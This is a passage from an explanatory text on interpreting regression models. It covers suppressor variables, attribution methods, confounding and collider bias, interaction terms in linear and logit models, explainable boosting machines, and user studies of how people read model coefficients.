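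They measured success by the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing gives 0.5. Patterns came close to 1 when the signal was strong. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much worse the predictions become, also levelled off at about 0.6. It scored the corner with only the distractor well above the corner with only the signal.

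Patterns succeed on this test partly because its data come from the kind of linear mixture that the conversion assumes and its definition of importance is close to what a pattern measures. The other methods' low scores show that they locate the signal poorly, but these methods may still describe the model well.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact formulas for a case with two features. The first is the class, coded 1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation s1. The second is only noise, with standard deviation s2, and c is the correlation between the two noises. The best weights are in the ratio

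1 : −c × s1/s2

When c = 0.8 and s1 is three times s2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the other weight, so keeping only the few features with the largest weights would not exclude the suppressor.

For the two electrodes, the common readings of importance are:

| Reading | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.71 | 0 |
| Rise in mean squared error if one shuffles the feature | 4 | 2 |
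| Share of variance no longer explained if one drops the feature and refits | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Wilming and colleagues found that the suppressor also gets a non-zero score from both versions of the Shapley value that Chen and colleagues compared, the one that follows the function and the one that follows the correlations. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would alter a decision, also change the suppressor, because the shortest route to the decision boundary runs along the weight vector. The analysis covers only linear data and a suppressor with no relation to the class. Wilming and colleagues expect real suppressors to carry a little of the signal, in which case it is unclear what the correct importance would be.

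### Additive models, local explanations, whitening and Shapley values

A generalized additive model replaces each product of a coefficient and a feature with a curve. Martin and Haufe (2026) report in *cc-Shapley* that research in 2025 found the same problem in these models. The electrode example shows why, since the best curves there are straight lines with slopes of 1 and −1.

A linear approximation of a nonlinear model around one prediction has the same weakness. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses an example with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and one source of noise, d, where x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. The class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign, so the best classifier uses the sign of (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). The slope of this product with respect to x3 is s1 − s2. If s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the slopes for x1,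 x2 and x3 are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor x3 appears to matter as much as x1. The paper's method, PatternLocal, gives x3 an attribution of zero.

Suppression depends on correlation, so an obvious remedy is to whiten the features, which means transforming them until they are uncorrelated. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five whitening transformations with 16 importance methods on images where a model has to tell a T-shaped block from an L-shaped one. Smoothing the background noise in these images correlates neighbouring pixels and so creates suppressors. Three of the transformations brought the average score across methods nearly back to its level with unsmoothed noise, but the gains varied a lot between methods and types of model.

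In the electrode example, sphering, one of the three better transformations, changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 0.89 and −0.45. The second transformed feature is (3x2 − x1)/√5, which does contain some of the signal. Its weight fairly measures its relation to the signal, but will mislead a reader who still thinks of the feature as the second electrode.

Martin and Haufe examine Shapley values with an example in which a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified model,

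glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0, 15 per cent of patients have it, and carbohydrate intake is unrelated to it. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds of diabetes are exactly linear:

z = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

At a glucose reading of 125, the model predicts a diabetes probability of 0.998 for a patient who ate nothing and 0.035 for one who ate 60 units of carbohydrate. Both predictions are right, but the odds ratio of 0.85 per unit of carbohydrate and the Shapley values both make a large breakfast look like protection against diabetes.

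Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, scores a feature while setting the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Setting a patient's glucose artificially breaks its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a score of zero. Knowing what the patient ate still makes a glucose reading more informative, and this gain counts toward glucose's score. In data on proteins inside cells, the protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein but mixed or negative Shapley values. With cc-Shapley, its relation stayed slightly positive. The method requires a causal diagram, and the number of models to fit grows very quickly with the number of features.

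Scoring each feature on its own, as patterns in effect do, is simpler but can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and the outcome is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it.

### Suppression at a variance inflation factor of 1.10

The variance inflation factor (VIF) cannot identify a suppressor. With a signal variance of 1, the VIF in the electrode example is 1 plus the variance of the heartbeat, so it is only 2 in the original version. If the heartbeat's variance is 0.1, the VIF is 1.1 and the best weights are still 1 and −1. The suppressor matters less in this case. The first electrode alone explains 91 per cent of the variation, and the standardised weights are 1.05 and −0.32.

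Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, report a possible case in real data. They trained classifiers to recognise the word "up" in the internal activity of several language models and of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. They tested whether the classifier's score was lower for phrases such as "pick up" when the phrase was more frequent or more predictable. In one version of the Whisper experiment, the weight of frequency was −0.09 when the regression left out predictability and 0.05 when it included it. The correlation between the two features was 0.31 and the VIF was 1.10.

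The change fits Shimono's condition for a reversed sign, because frequency's correlation with the score, −0.022, lies between zero and 0.31 times predictability's correlation of −0.129. A low VIF cannot rule out a reversal, because the VIF depends only on how the features relate to each other, and a reversal also depends on how each relates to the outcome. Houghton and colleagues checked ten conditions, all with VIFs between 1.07 and 1.13. Their own test flagged three for a possible reversal, but the sign differed between the two models only in the condition discussed here.

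They conclude that the joint model hid a real negative effect of frequency. The evidence is weak, since the 95 per cent intervals for the two weights, −0.18 to 0.01 and −0.11 to 0.22, both include zero. They also call any such change of sign "suppression", so frequency, unlike the second electrode, may be related to the outcome.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In the four-pupil example, the weight on tuition was 2.5 marks per hour when the model left out homework and 2 marks per hour when the model included it. If the same relations held in a large population, we would need to know why tuition and homework go together to tell which number is the effect of tuition.

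Suppose parents pay for tuition when they see a child doing a lot of homework. Homework then affects both tuition and marks, which makes it a confounder. The extra half mark comes from homework that these pupils were doing anyway, so the effect of tuition is 2 marks per hour. Now suppose instead that tutors set the homework. Homework is then a mediator, a step through which tuition raises marks. Each hour of tuition adds 2 marks directly and half a mark through the half hour of extra homework, so the total effect is 2.5 marks per hour. The data are the same in both cases, so no statistical test on these three variables could distinguish the two cases.

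A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect. In the breakfast example, blood glucose is a collider because it rises with both carbohydrate and diabetes. Among patients with the same glucose, those who ate more carbohydrate are less likely to have diabetes, since breakfast already accounts for their glucose level. Including a collider in the model therefore creates an association between its two causes even when neither affects the other. Martin and Haufe regard suppression and this collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

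| Added feature | Coefficient of interest | Without the added feature | With it | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework as a confounder | Tuition | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Homework as a mediator | Tuition | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Glucose, a collider | Carbohydrate | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |

Adding features until a model predicts as well as possible would include all three. This is right for prediction, and a doctor diagnosing diabetes should use both glucose and breakfast. But in two of the three cases, adding the feature is a mistake if the goal is to estimate an effect.

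### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe the participants in their first table and list all the coefficients of a regression in their second. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland used the name "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013 for reading each of these coefficients as the effect of its feature. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a model applies the same set of adjustments to every feature, although different features usually need different ones.

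If homework is the confounder in the pupils' model, the tuition coefficient of 2 is a total effect. The homework coefficient of 1 leaves out the part of homework's effect that comes through tuition, because the model holds tuition fixed. The total effect of homework is 3, the slope from the regression on homework alone, provided that nothing else affects both homework and marks. A table listing 2 and 1 side by side would suggest that tuition matters twice as much as homework, although homework has the larger total effect.

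*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, advises that only the coefficient of the exposure (the feature whose effect is under study) matters for estimating a causal effect, and that the others are not worth reporting. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model.

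The exposure's coefficient estimates a causal effect if people with different values of the exposure are comparable after adjustment for the other features, and if the form of the model is right. Random assignment makes people comparable by design. Without it, the model has to include the confounders and leave out colliders. It also has to leave out mediators if the aim is to estimate the total effect. The form of the model includes the assumption that the effect is the same at every value of the other features. In logistic regression, a treatment's odds ratio depends on which other features the model includes, even when the treatment is randomly assigned.

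*How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) points out that adjusting for a badly measured confounder removes less of the confounding. Suppose homework is a confounder, but pupils report it with errors that vary as much as homework does. The coefficient of tuition is then 2.33, so the adjustment removes only a third of the excess over 2. Errors in the exposure and the outcome can distort the estimate more. In the paper's invented example, a hospital programme lowers neonatal mortality by 0.3, but misrecording which hospitals used it and misclassifying some deaths as stillbirths shrink the estimated reduction to 0.09.

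### A correct answer about the model

One could reply that a suppressor's weight correctly describes the model. In the electrode example, the prediction does fall by 1 when x2 rises by 1, and Haufe and colleagues agree that such weights are needed to filter out noise. Wilming and colleagues (2021) likewise distinguish features that influence the model from features associated with the outcome.

For someone auditing the model, the reply is right and the pattern can be misleading. One of Wilming and colleagues' examples is a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the baseline for each sex. The pattern for sex is zero, yet changing the sex in a patient's record can change the diagnosis, which a regulator would want to know. Likewise, an engineer who removed the second electrode because its pattern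 is zero would leave the heartbeat in every prediction.

A feature can also have an effect without being associated with the outcome. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses data in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die. The death rate is 56 per cent in one sex and 40 per cent in the other, and the treatment is more common in the sex with the higher rate. With the reported correlations, the formula for two correlated features gives the treatment a standardised weight of −0.04, so treated patients die slightly less often than untreated patients of the same sex. If sex is the only confounder, this small weight reflects a real benefit, even though the pattern would be zero. Wilming and colleagues' proposed definition of importance would then exclude a treatment that works.

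The reply does not justify the common practice of treating weights as discoveries about brain regions or risk factors. Weights of 1 and −1 fit the two electrodes, where x2 is unrelated to the outcome, but they would also fit two independent causes, one that raises the outcome and one that lowers it. The patterns differ (1 and 0 for the electrodes, 0.5 and −0.5 for independent causes with equal variances), but calculating them requires the covariances of the features, which are not among the model's parameters.

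## Interactions and coefficients that depend on other features

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The usual way to include an interaction in a regression is to add the product of the two features as a term with its own coefficient. Least squares works as before, but a single coefficient no longer describes a feature's effect.

### Product terms and the choice of origin

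Suppose an invented model predicts the yield of a plot from bags of fertiliser, x1, and centimetres of rain in the month after sowing, x2:

y = 10 − 3x1 + x2 + 0.5x1x2

An extra bag of fertiliser changes the predicted yield by −3 + 0.5x2, where x2 is the month's rainfall in cm. The change is −3 units with no rain, 0 at 6 cm and +2 at 10 cm. The coefficient −3 is therefore the slope of fertiliser at zero rain. If every month in the data had between 7 and 14 cm of rain, fertiliser raised the predicted yield in all of them. Its coefficient is still negative because it describes a month with no rain, which is outside the range of the data.

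We can measure rain from 10 cm instead. With v = x2 − 10, the same model becomes

y = 20 + 2x1 + v + 0.5x1v

Every prediction is the same, but the coefficient of fertiliser has changed from −3 to 2. Moving the zero point of a feature changes only the intercept in a model without interactions, but with a product term it also changes the coefficient of the other feature in the product.

The p-value for x1 also changes, because it tests whether fertiliser matters at whichever rainfall is chosen as zero. If rain is measured from 6 cm, where the slope is exactly zero, the effect is not significant. The p-value of the product term is the same in every version. Analysts often centre features on their averages because x1 and x1x2 tend to be collinear in raw units. Centring lowers the variance inflation factors, but it doesn't change the estimated slope of fertiliser at 10 cm of rain or its standard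 error.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give the general rule. For y = a + bx1 + cx2 + dx1x2 and any two numbers α and β,

y = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)x1 + (c + dα)x2 + d(x1 − α)(x2 − β)

The terms that contain only one feature are called main effects. If a = 0 and b = c = d = 1, setting α = β = −1 makes both main effects vanish, because x1 + x2 + x1x2 = (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1. So one analyst could report that each feature matters on its own, and another that the two matter only in combination, even though both are describing the same function.

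The rule also explains why modellers normally keep x1 and x2 in a model that contains x1x2. Without its own term, x1 must have a slope of zero wherever x2 is zero, so moving the zero point of x2 would change the predictions, just as it does in a model without an intercept.

### Coding yes-or-no features

For a yes-or-no feature, the choice of origin is a choice of coding. Take the rule "both features are on", which returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1 and returns 0 otherwise. In 0/1 coding this is simply x1x2, with no main effects. Now code each feature as −1 for off and +1 for on, so that x = (1 + s)/2. Multiplying out gives

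x1x2 = ¼ + ¼s1 + ¼s2 + ¼s1s2

The rule now has an intercept, two main effects and an interaction, all equal to ¼. Other rules change in the same way:

| Rule | 0/1 coding | −1/+1 coding |
|---|---|---|
| Both are on | x1x2 | ¼ + ¼s1 + ¼s2 + ¼s1s2 |
| At least one is on | x1 + x2 − x1x2 | ¾ + ¼s1 + ¼s2 − ¼s1s2 |
| Exactly one is on | x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 | ½ − ½s1s2 |

In 0/1 coding, the coefficient of x1 is its effect when the other feature is off. In −1/+1 coding, it is half the average of its effects with the other feature off and on. For the function "both are on", those effects are 0 and 1, so the coefficient is 0 in the first coding and ¼ in the second. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that "both" and "at least one" contain the same interaction, since each is "exactly one" plus main effects. In their formulas, however, the two interactions are equal in size but opposite in sign.

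The coding can affect research conclusions. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a simulation study of genetic data that suggested random forests, which average many decision trees, are poor at learning interactions. One of its models was x1x2 and another was x1 + x2 + x1x2. In 0/1 coding, both have the same interaction and only the second has main effects. Averaged over the other feature, each feature's effect is 0.5 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. The forests had recovered interactions better when these averaged effects were stronger, which is a more favourable result than the original.

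Recoding the features does not change the predictions, the slope of one feature at a stated value of the other (such as 2 units per bag at 10 cm of rain), or the difference between two such slopes. Shifting the origin does not change the coefficient of the product term, but changing the units does. The coefficient falls from 1 to ¼ in the table because the step from −1 to +1 is two units long in each feature. Shifting the origin changes the main-effect coefficients, so readers cannot interpret them without knowing where each feature's zero is.

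Transforming the outcome can remove an interaction. If y = x1x2 and both features are positive, then log y = log x1 + log x2, which has no interaction term. The link functions of logistic and probit regression also transform the expected outcome, so whether a model needs an interaction can depend on the link.

### Interactions in probability without a product term

The exam model used earlier, z = −3 + 0.8x1 + 0.6x2, has no product term, but tuition and homework still interact in probability, because the marginal effect of tuition, b1p(1 − p), changes with homework. Differentiating it with respect to x2 gives

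cross-derivative = b1b2p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

For a pupil with no tuition or homework, p is 0.047 and the cross-derivative is 0.020, so extra homework raises the marginal effect of tuition. For the pupil with 3 hours of tuition and 2 of homework, p is 0.646 and the cross-derivative is −0.032, so extra homework lowers that effect. The cross-derivative changes sign at the decision boundary, where it is zero. In a probit model the cross-derivative is −b1b2zφ(z), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and it changes sign at the same boundary.

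With a product term, the logit formula gains a second part:

b12p(1 − p) + (b1 + b12x2)(b2 + b12x1)p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, argued that this whole expression is the interaction effect, whereas most researchers had looked only at b12 or at the first part of the expression. They found 72 articles with interaction terms in nonlinear models in 13 economics journals between 1980 and 2000, and judged that none had interpreted the coefficient correctly. With Hua Wang, they published software to calculate the effect, and *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, by Norton, Wang and Ai, gives four consequences. The effect can be non-zero when b12 is zero, and testing b12 does not test the effect. Its size depends on every feature in the model, and its sign can differ from one person to another,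 so it need not match the sign of b12.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, gives the example of a person deciding whether to buy a house based on how much they like it (x1) and how good an investment it is (x2). Suppose the log-odds of buying are x1 + x2 + 0.25x1x2, so the interaction coefficient is positive. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.17 to the probability when x2 is 1, but only 0.09 when x2 is 2, because the probability is already closer to 1. The interaction in probability between x2 = 1 and x2 = 2 is therefore −0.08. Between x2 = −2 and x2 = −1, where the probabilities are lower, it is +0.11.

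### Replies to Ai and Norton

Simonsohn separates two sources of interaction. In a conceptual interaction, one feature changes how much another matters, and the product term in a logit model captures this. A mechanical interaction arises only because the probability curve bends, so every pair of features with non-zero coefficients has one, even if the features have nothing to do with each other. For example, a buyer who loves a house's kitchen is already likely to buy, so the wardrobes can change the probability less.

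Whether an interaction should include the ceiling depends on the question. Simonsohn gives the example of a programme that texts parents when a student misses a homework assignment, where a researcher asks whether the messages help strong students less. A school that wants more students to get an A should include the ceiling, since strong students would get one anyway. For a psychologist who uses grades as a sign of involvement and wants to know whether the messages changed it, Simonsohn advises using the coefficient.

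Ai and Norton's method averages the interaction over all cases. Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, replied that tests of such quantities are not necessarily informative, and suggested examining the effects without statistical tests. Simonsohn agrees that the average can be uninformative, since +0.11 and −0.08 average to 0.015, which describes neither end of the curve. Researchers can plot the effects instead, but few do. *Taking Distributions Seriously* reviewed 15 years of articles and found that only about 12 per cent plotted marginal effects at the features' means, and 3 per cent at other representative values.

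*Stata tip 87* (Buis 2010) recommends presenting interactions as ratios, which need no extra software. In a logit model with two yes-or-no features, the odds ratio of x1 is e^(b1) when x2 is 0 and e^(b1 + b12) when x2 is 1, so e^(b12) is the ratio of the two odds ratios. Norton and colleagues warn that people often mistake e^(b12) for an odds ratio. *Linear Model and Extensions* treats the two definitions of interaction as measures on different scales, and considers the logistic model a natural choice for a researcher who measures effects by odds ratios.

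Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019), in *Stata tip 134*, use four probabilities to show how much the scale matters. In one reading of their example, the probability of the outcome rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in a control group and from 0.10 to 0.19 in a treated group.

| Measure of change | Control group | Treated group | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.04, so the treated group changed more |
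| Ratio of probabilities | 2.0 | 1.9 | × 0.95, so the treated group changed less |
| Odds ratio | 2.11 | 2.11 | × 1.00, so the groups changed equally |

Dow and colleagues advise reporting interactions both as differences and as ratios, unless there is a strong theoretical reason to prefer one. They note that some authors cite Buis to justify reporting only ratios, although Buis held that differences and ratios answer different questions. They add that with a better-matched control group, the two measures would at least agree in sign.

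Puhani's *The Treatment Effect, the Cross Difference, and the Interaction Term* gives another reply, which the same figures illustrate. The effect of a treatment is the gap between what happened to the treated group and what would have happened to it without treatment. If the treated group's odds would have risen by the same factor as the control group's, its probability would have reached 0.19 anyway. The effect is then zero, as is the logit coefficient of the product term, and the difference of 0.04 comes entirely from the model's nonlinearity. Puhani shows that in such models the treatment effect always has the same sign as that coefficient. But if both probabilities would have risen by 0.05 without treatment, the effect is 0.04. The four probabilities are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

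Simonsohn's advice to use the coefficient relies on a similar assumption, that features which work separately add up in log-odds. Researchers in a field sometimes have reasons to choose another scale. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) reports that data on smoking and asbestos show no interaction in ratios of probabilities or in odds ratios (p = 0.96 for both). But two factors that each multiply a risk raise it by more together than the sum of their separate increases. For example, if one multiplies a risk of 1 in 1,000 by 5 and the other by 10, people exposed to both have a risk of 50 in 1,000, while adding the separate increases would give 14 in 1,000. The paper therefore advises researchers to choose the effect measure that fits their hypothesis first, and then a model that estimates it directly.

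Rainey (2015), in *Compression and Conditional Effects*, argues that omitting the product term from a logistic or probit regression biases it towards finding an interaction in probability. Some political scientists have argued that the term is redundant when a theory predicts such an interaction, because the curve is already nonlinear. Suppose two binary features define four equally large groups with true probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25. Each feature adds 0.10 whether the other is on or off, so the interaction in probability is zero. A logistic regression without a product term, fitted by maximum likelihood, gives about 0.064, 0.136, 0.136 and 0.264, which implies an interaction of nearly 0.06. Adding the term lets the model reproduce all four probabilities. Researchers who report interactions in probability should therefore include it, even if they never interpret its coefficient.

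### Additive models and pairwise tables

A product term allows only one form of interaction, in which the slope of one feature changes in a straight line with the other. Generalized additive models, which came up earlier in connection with suppressors, relax the straight lines themselves:

f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fk(xk)

For yes-or-no outcomes, this sum is usually the log-odds. As Zapata Gonzalez notes in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (2026), a reader can see each feature's contribution from its curve. The curve for x1 has the same shape whatever values the other features take, which keeps the model readable but also makes it miss any interaction on the scale of the sum.

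Pairwise versions add functions of two features, such as f12(x1, x2), which a reader can view as a heatmap. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, stop at pairs because functions of three or more features are difficult to display. They give models up to four stars for satisfying constraints such as additivity, sparsity and smoothness. Linear and logistic regression get four stars. Generalized additive models get three and a half, as does GAMI-Net, their own pairwise model, which fits small neural networks. The stars reflect the judgement of two model-risk specialists at a bank and don't measure what readers understand.

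The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a pairwise additive model made of small decision trees. A tree with a single split produces a step at one value of one feature. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors, so the steps for each feature add up to a staircase-shaped curve. Trees that split on two features add up to a table for that pair. The user decides how many pairs to include, which matters because 20 features have 190 possible pairs.

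### Dividing an effect between curves and tables

Additive models with interactions have the same ambiguity as product terms, but to a greater degree. One can add any curve in x1 to the table f12 and subtract it from f1 without changing any prediction. The curve f1, viewed alone, may therefore have almost any shape.

Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by defining a pure interaction as the variation in the outcome that no function of fewer features can represent. This amounts to requiring that every row and every column of the table average zero. For "both features are on", with all four combinations equally common, the calculation goes as follows:

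1. Start with the table alone, which has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) for x1 off and on.
2. Subtract each row's average, 0 and 0.5, and add it to the curve for x1. The rows become (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5).
3. Subtract each column's average, −0.25 and 0.25, and add it to the curve for x2. The rows become (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25).
4. Subtract the average of the curve for x1, which is 0.25, and add it to the intercept.

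The result is an intercept of 0.25, two curves that take the values −0.25 and 0.25, and a table with entries of the same size, as in −1/+1 coding. When the combinations are not equally common, correcting the columns can undo some of the correction to the rows, so the algorithm repeats the steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly, and in their simulations the first round moved almost all of the shared effect. The division is unique as long as the distribution of the features is not degenerate.

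It is unique only for a given distribution, however, because the averages depend on how common each value is. If the two features are independent and each is on with probability q, then

x1x2 = q² + q(x1 − q) + q(x2 − q) + (x1 − q)(x2 − q)

The main effect of each feature is q, and the last term is the pure interaction. The share of the rule's variation that belongs to each part changes greatly with q:

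| Share of cases with each feature on | Main effect of each feature | Variation due to the two main effects | Variation due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% | 5% |

The rule is the same each time, but banks in different cities could correctly describe it differently for their own customers, one as almost entirely an interaction and the other as two separate effects.

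In a linear model with independent features, subtracting each feature's average before multiplying gives the pure interaction directly. Correlation complicates this. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.5,

x1x2 = −0.3 + 0.4x1² + 0.4x2² + pure interaction

When two features are positively correlated, one tends to be high when the other is, so their product rises roughly with the square of either. A significant product term may then come from a curved effect of one feature that the model has no other way to represent.

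Lengerich and colleagues applied the method to several fitted models. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, built from trees with two splits, the table for latitude and longitude originally put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. After the adjustment, it showed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. In similar models of reoffending, many main effects had the opposite sign to those in purely additive models, and the adjustment brought them into much closer agreement. The size of the effects still depended on the distribution used. They tried one that makes every combination of values equally common, one that follows the data, and a mixture of the two. The first gives weight to combinations that may never occur, such as a latitude and longitude out at sea.

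EBMs changed less, because they fit the curves first and use pairwise interactions only for what remains. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for age barely moved, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which took part in many interactions, changed noticeably. Some curves also became more jagged after adjustment. Since the predictions are the same, the roughness must already have been in the interaction tables. GAMI-Net deals with the ambiguity during fitting, through a constraint that keeps main effects distinct from the interactions built on them.

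For an additive model of log-odds, the adjustment removes from the tables everything that single-feature curves can express on that scale, but the features still interact in probability. The choice of scale has to be made separately.

### What richer terms gain in accuracy

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark from January 2026, compared nine interpretable methods for regression on 137 real data sets with numerical outcomes, and seven for classification on 79 real data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. It trained each method on half of the data, tuned the settings on a quarter and tested on the remaining quarter. It did this for four different splits of each data set and took the median score, which required more than 700,000 training runs. It scored regression by R², the share of variation explained, and classification by F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that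 are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

In regression, richer terms clearly helped. A test of the methods' average ranks put EBMs alone in first place. The second group consisted of three methods:

- symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula
- IGANN, an additive neural network whose curves start as straight lines and bend only where necessary
- polynomial regression with a lasso penalty, which adds products and powers of the features to a linear model

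The last group contained linear regression, the lasso, generalized linear models, decision trees and nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar cases. Linear models did worse on data sets with strongly nonlinear relationships. When a single feature was highly correlated with the outcome, all the methods performed similarly.

Because EBMs have both curves and interactions, the benchmark does not show how much of their gain comes from each. An earlier study found that IGANN could outperform EBMs, and the 2026 paper attributes the discrepancy to that study not allowing EBMs any interactions. If this is correct, the pairwise tables account for a good part of EBMs' advantage.

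Some of the gain disappeared when the models were tested on a quarter of the outcome's range that the training data had left out. Polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking, while the lasso held up better. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN stayed at the top. EBMs lost accuracy as the number of features grew, whereas linear models were relatively robust.

In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage, naive Bayes did badly, and the scores of the other methods, including logistic regression, overlapped too much to give a stable order. F1 depends only on which side of a cutoff each case falls, so a method could predict better probabilities without getting a higher F1. But the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, showed no clear order either. A model that predicted the methods' average performance from properties of the data set, such as its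 size and nonlinearity, explained 64 per cent of the variation in regression and 28 per cent in classification.

The richer methods took ten to a hundred times as much computation as the simplest ones, and they leave the reader more to examine. Polynomial regression kept many more non-zero terms than the ordinary lasso, and the number of such terms was the benchmark's only measure of readability for linear models. For a yes-or-no outcome, the benchmark recommends training several methods and comparing them. If logistic regression scores as well as an EBM, there is little reason to use the EBM and have its curves and tables to interpret.

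## Testing whether linear models can be followed, by people and by algorithms

The 2026 benchmark of interpretable methods measured the readability of linear models by counting their non-zero terms, which does not show what a person can do with those terms. Two groups of researchers tested this directly by giving people the coefficients of small linear models and recording how well the participants could predict the output. Theorists have instead worked out how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions.

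### Flat prices with visible and hidden coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 non-specialist online workers in the United States estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. The experiments varied only whether the model used two of these features or all eight, and whether its coefficients were visible.

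The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The eight-feature model has the same intercept and the same coefficients for these two features, and only its other six coefficients were fitted. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two models' predictions were the same for all but one of the test flats, so differences in people's behaviour should come from the presentation.

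In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then saw twelve new ones. For each new flat they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A comparison group worked without any model.

People who saw two coefficients came closest to guessing the model's output. Those who saw eight did worst, even compared with people who saw none. One of the eight, for total rooms, was negative because that feature correlates with bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers suspect the negative sign confused some participants.

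Being able to predict the model's output did not lead people to rely on it more. Their own estimates were about as far from its predictions when they saw a model with two coefficients as when they saw an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. The model was more accurate than they were, so on typical flats they would have done better to copy it. They were still more accurate than people who had no model.

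The last two flats tested whether people would notice a mistake by the model. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms because it doesn't account for how many a one-bedroom flat can use. People who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The other unusual flat was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that flat, people without a model gave the best estimates and those who saw coefficients gave the worst.

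A second experiment with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the New York level gave nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the flats before they knew that a model existed, then revised their prices after seeing its predictions. This experiment measured how far they moved towards the model. Someone who goes from $1.0 million to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.4 million has moved half the way. Visible coefficients again made no difference to how much people followed the model, and neither did labelling the closed box "Human Expert". Unlike before, visible coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

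Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the earlier harm. People who can predict the model well may anchor on its inflated price, because their guess of its output stays on the screen while they make their own estimate. Or the coefficients may overload people, so that they overlook the flat's odd layout. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that anchor by no longer asking participants to guess the model's output. The harm still occurred, which favours overload. It disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

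One flat in that experiment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. By the model's coefficients, it is worth 2 × $350,000 − 438 × $1,000 = $262,000 more than an ordinary flat of 788 square feet with one bathroom. Anyone who does this subtraction can see that the model is wrong, and the researchers found their test cases by noticing the large bathroom coefficient. People looking for a flaw could find it in the coefficients, but participants were pricing flats one after another and had no reason to check the model.

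### Alice, Bob and an odds ratio of 5

The model of flat prices has no link function, so its coefficients are in dollars. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of a logistic link. Its example is a risk model that classifies anyone with a probability of 0.5 or more as high-risk. One feature has a coefficient of 1.61, an odds ratio of 5.

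Alice has a risk of 0.10 and Bob has a risk of 0.25. A one-unit rise in the feature multiplies the odds by five. Alice's odds go from 1/9 to 5/9 and her risk rises to 0.36, while Bob's odds go from 1/3 to 5/3 and his risk rises to 0.63. They received the same explanation, but only Bob becomes high-risk, and neither could have known this without converting to odds and back.

The proposed remedy replaces the sigmoid with a straight line:

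probability = 0.5 + z/5.2

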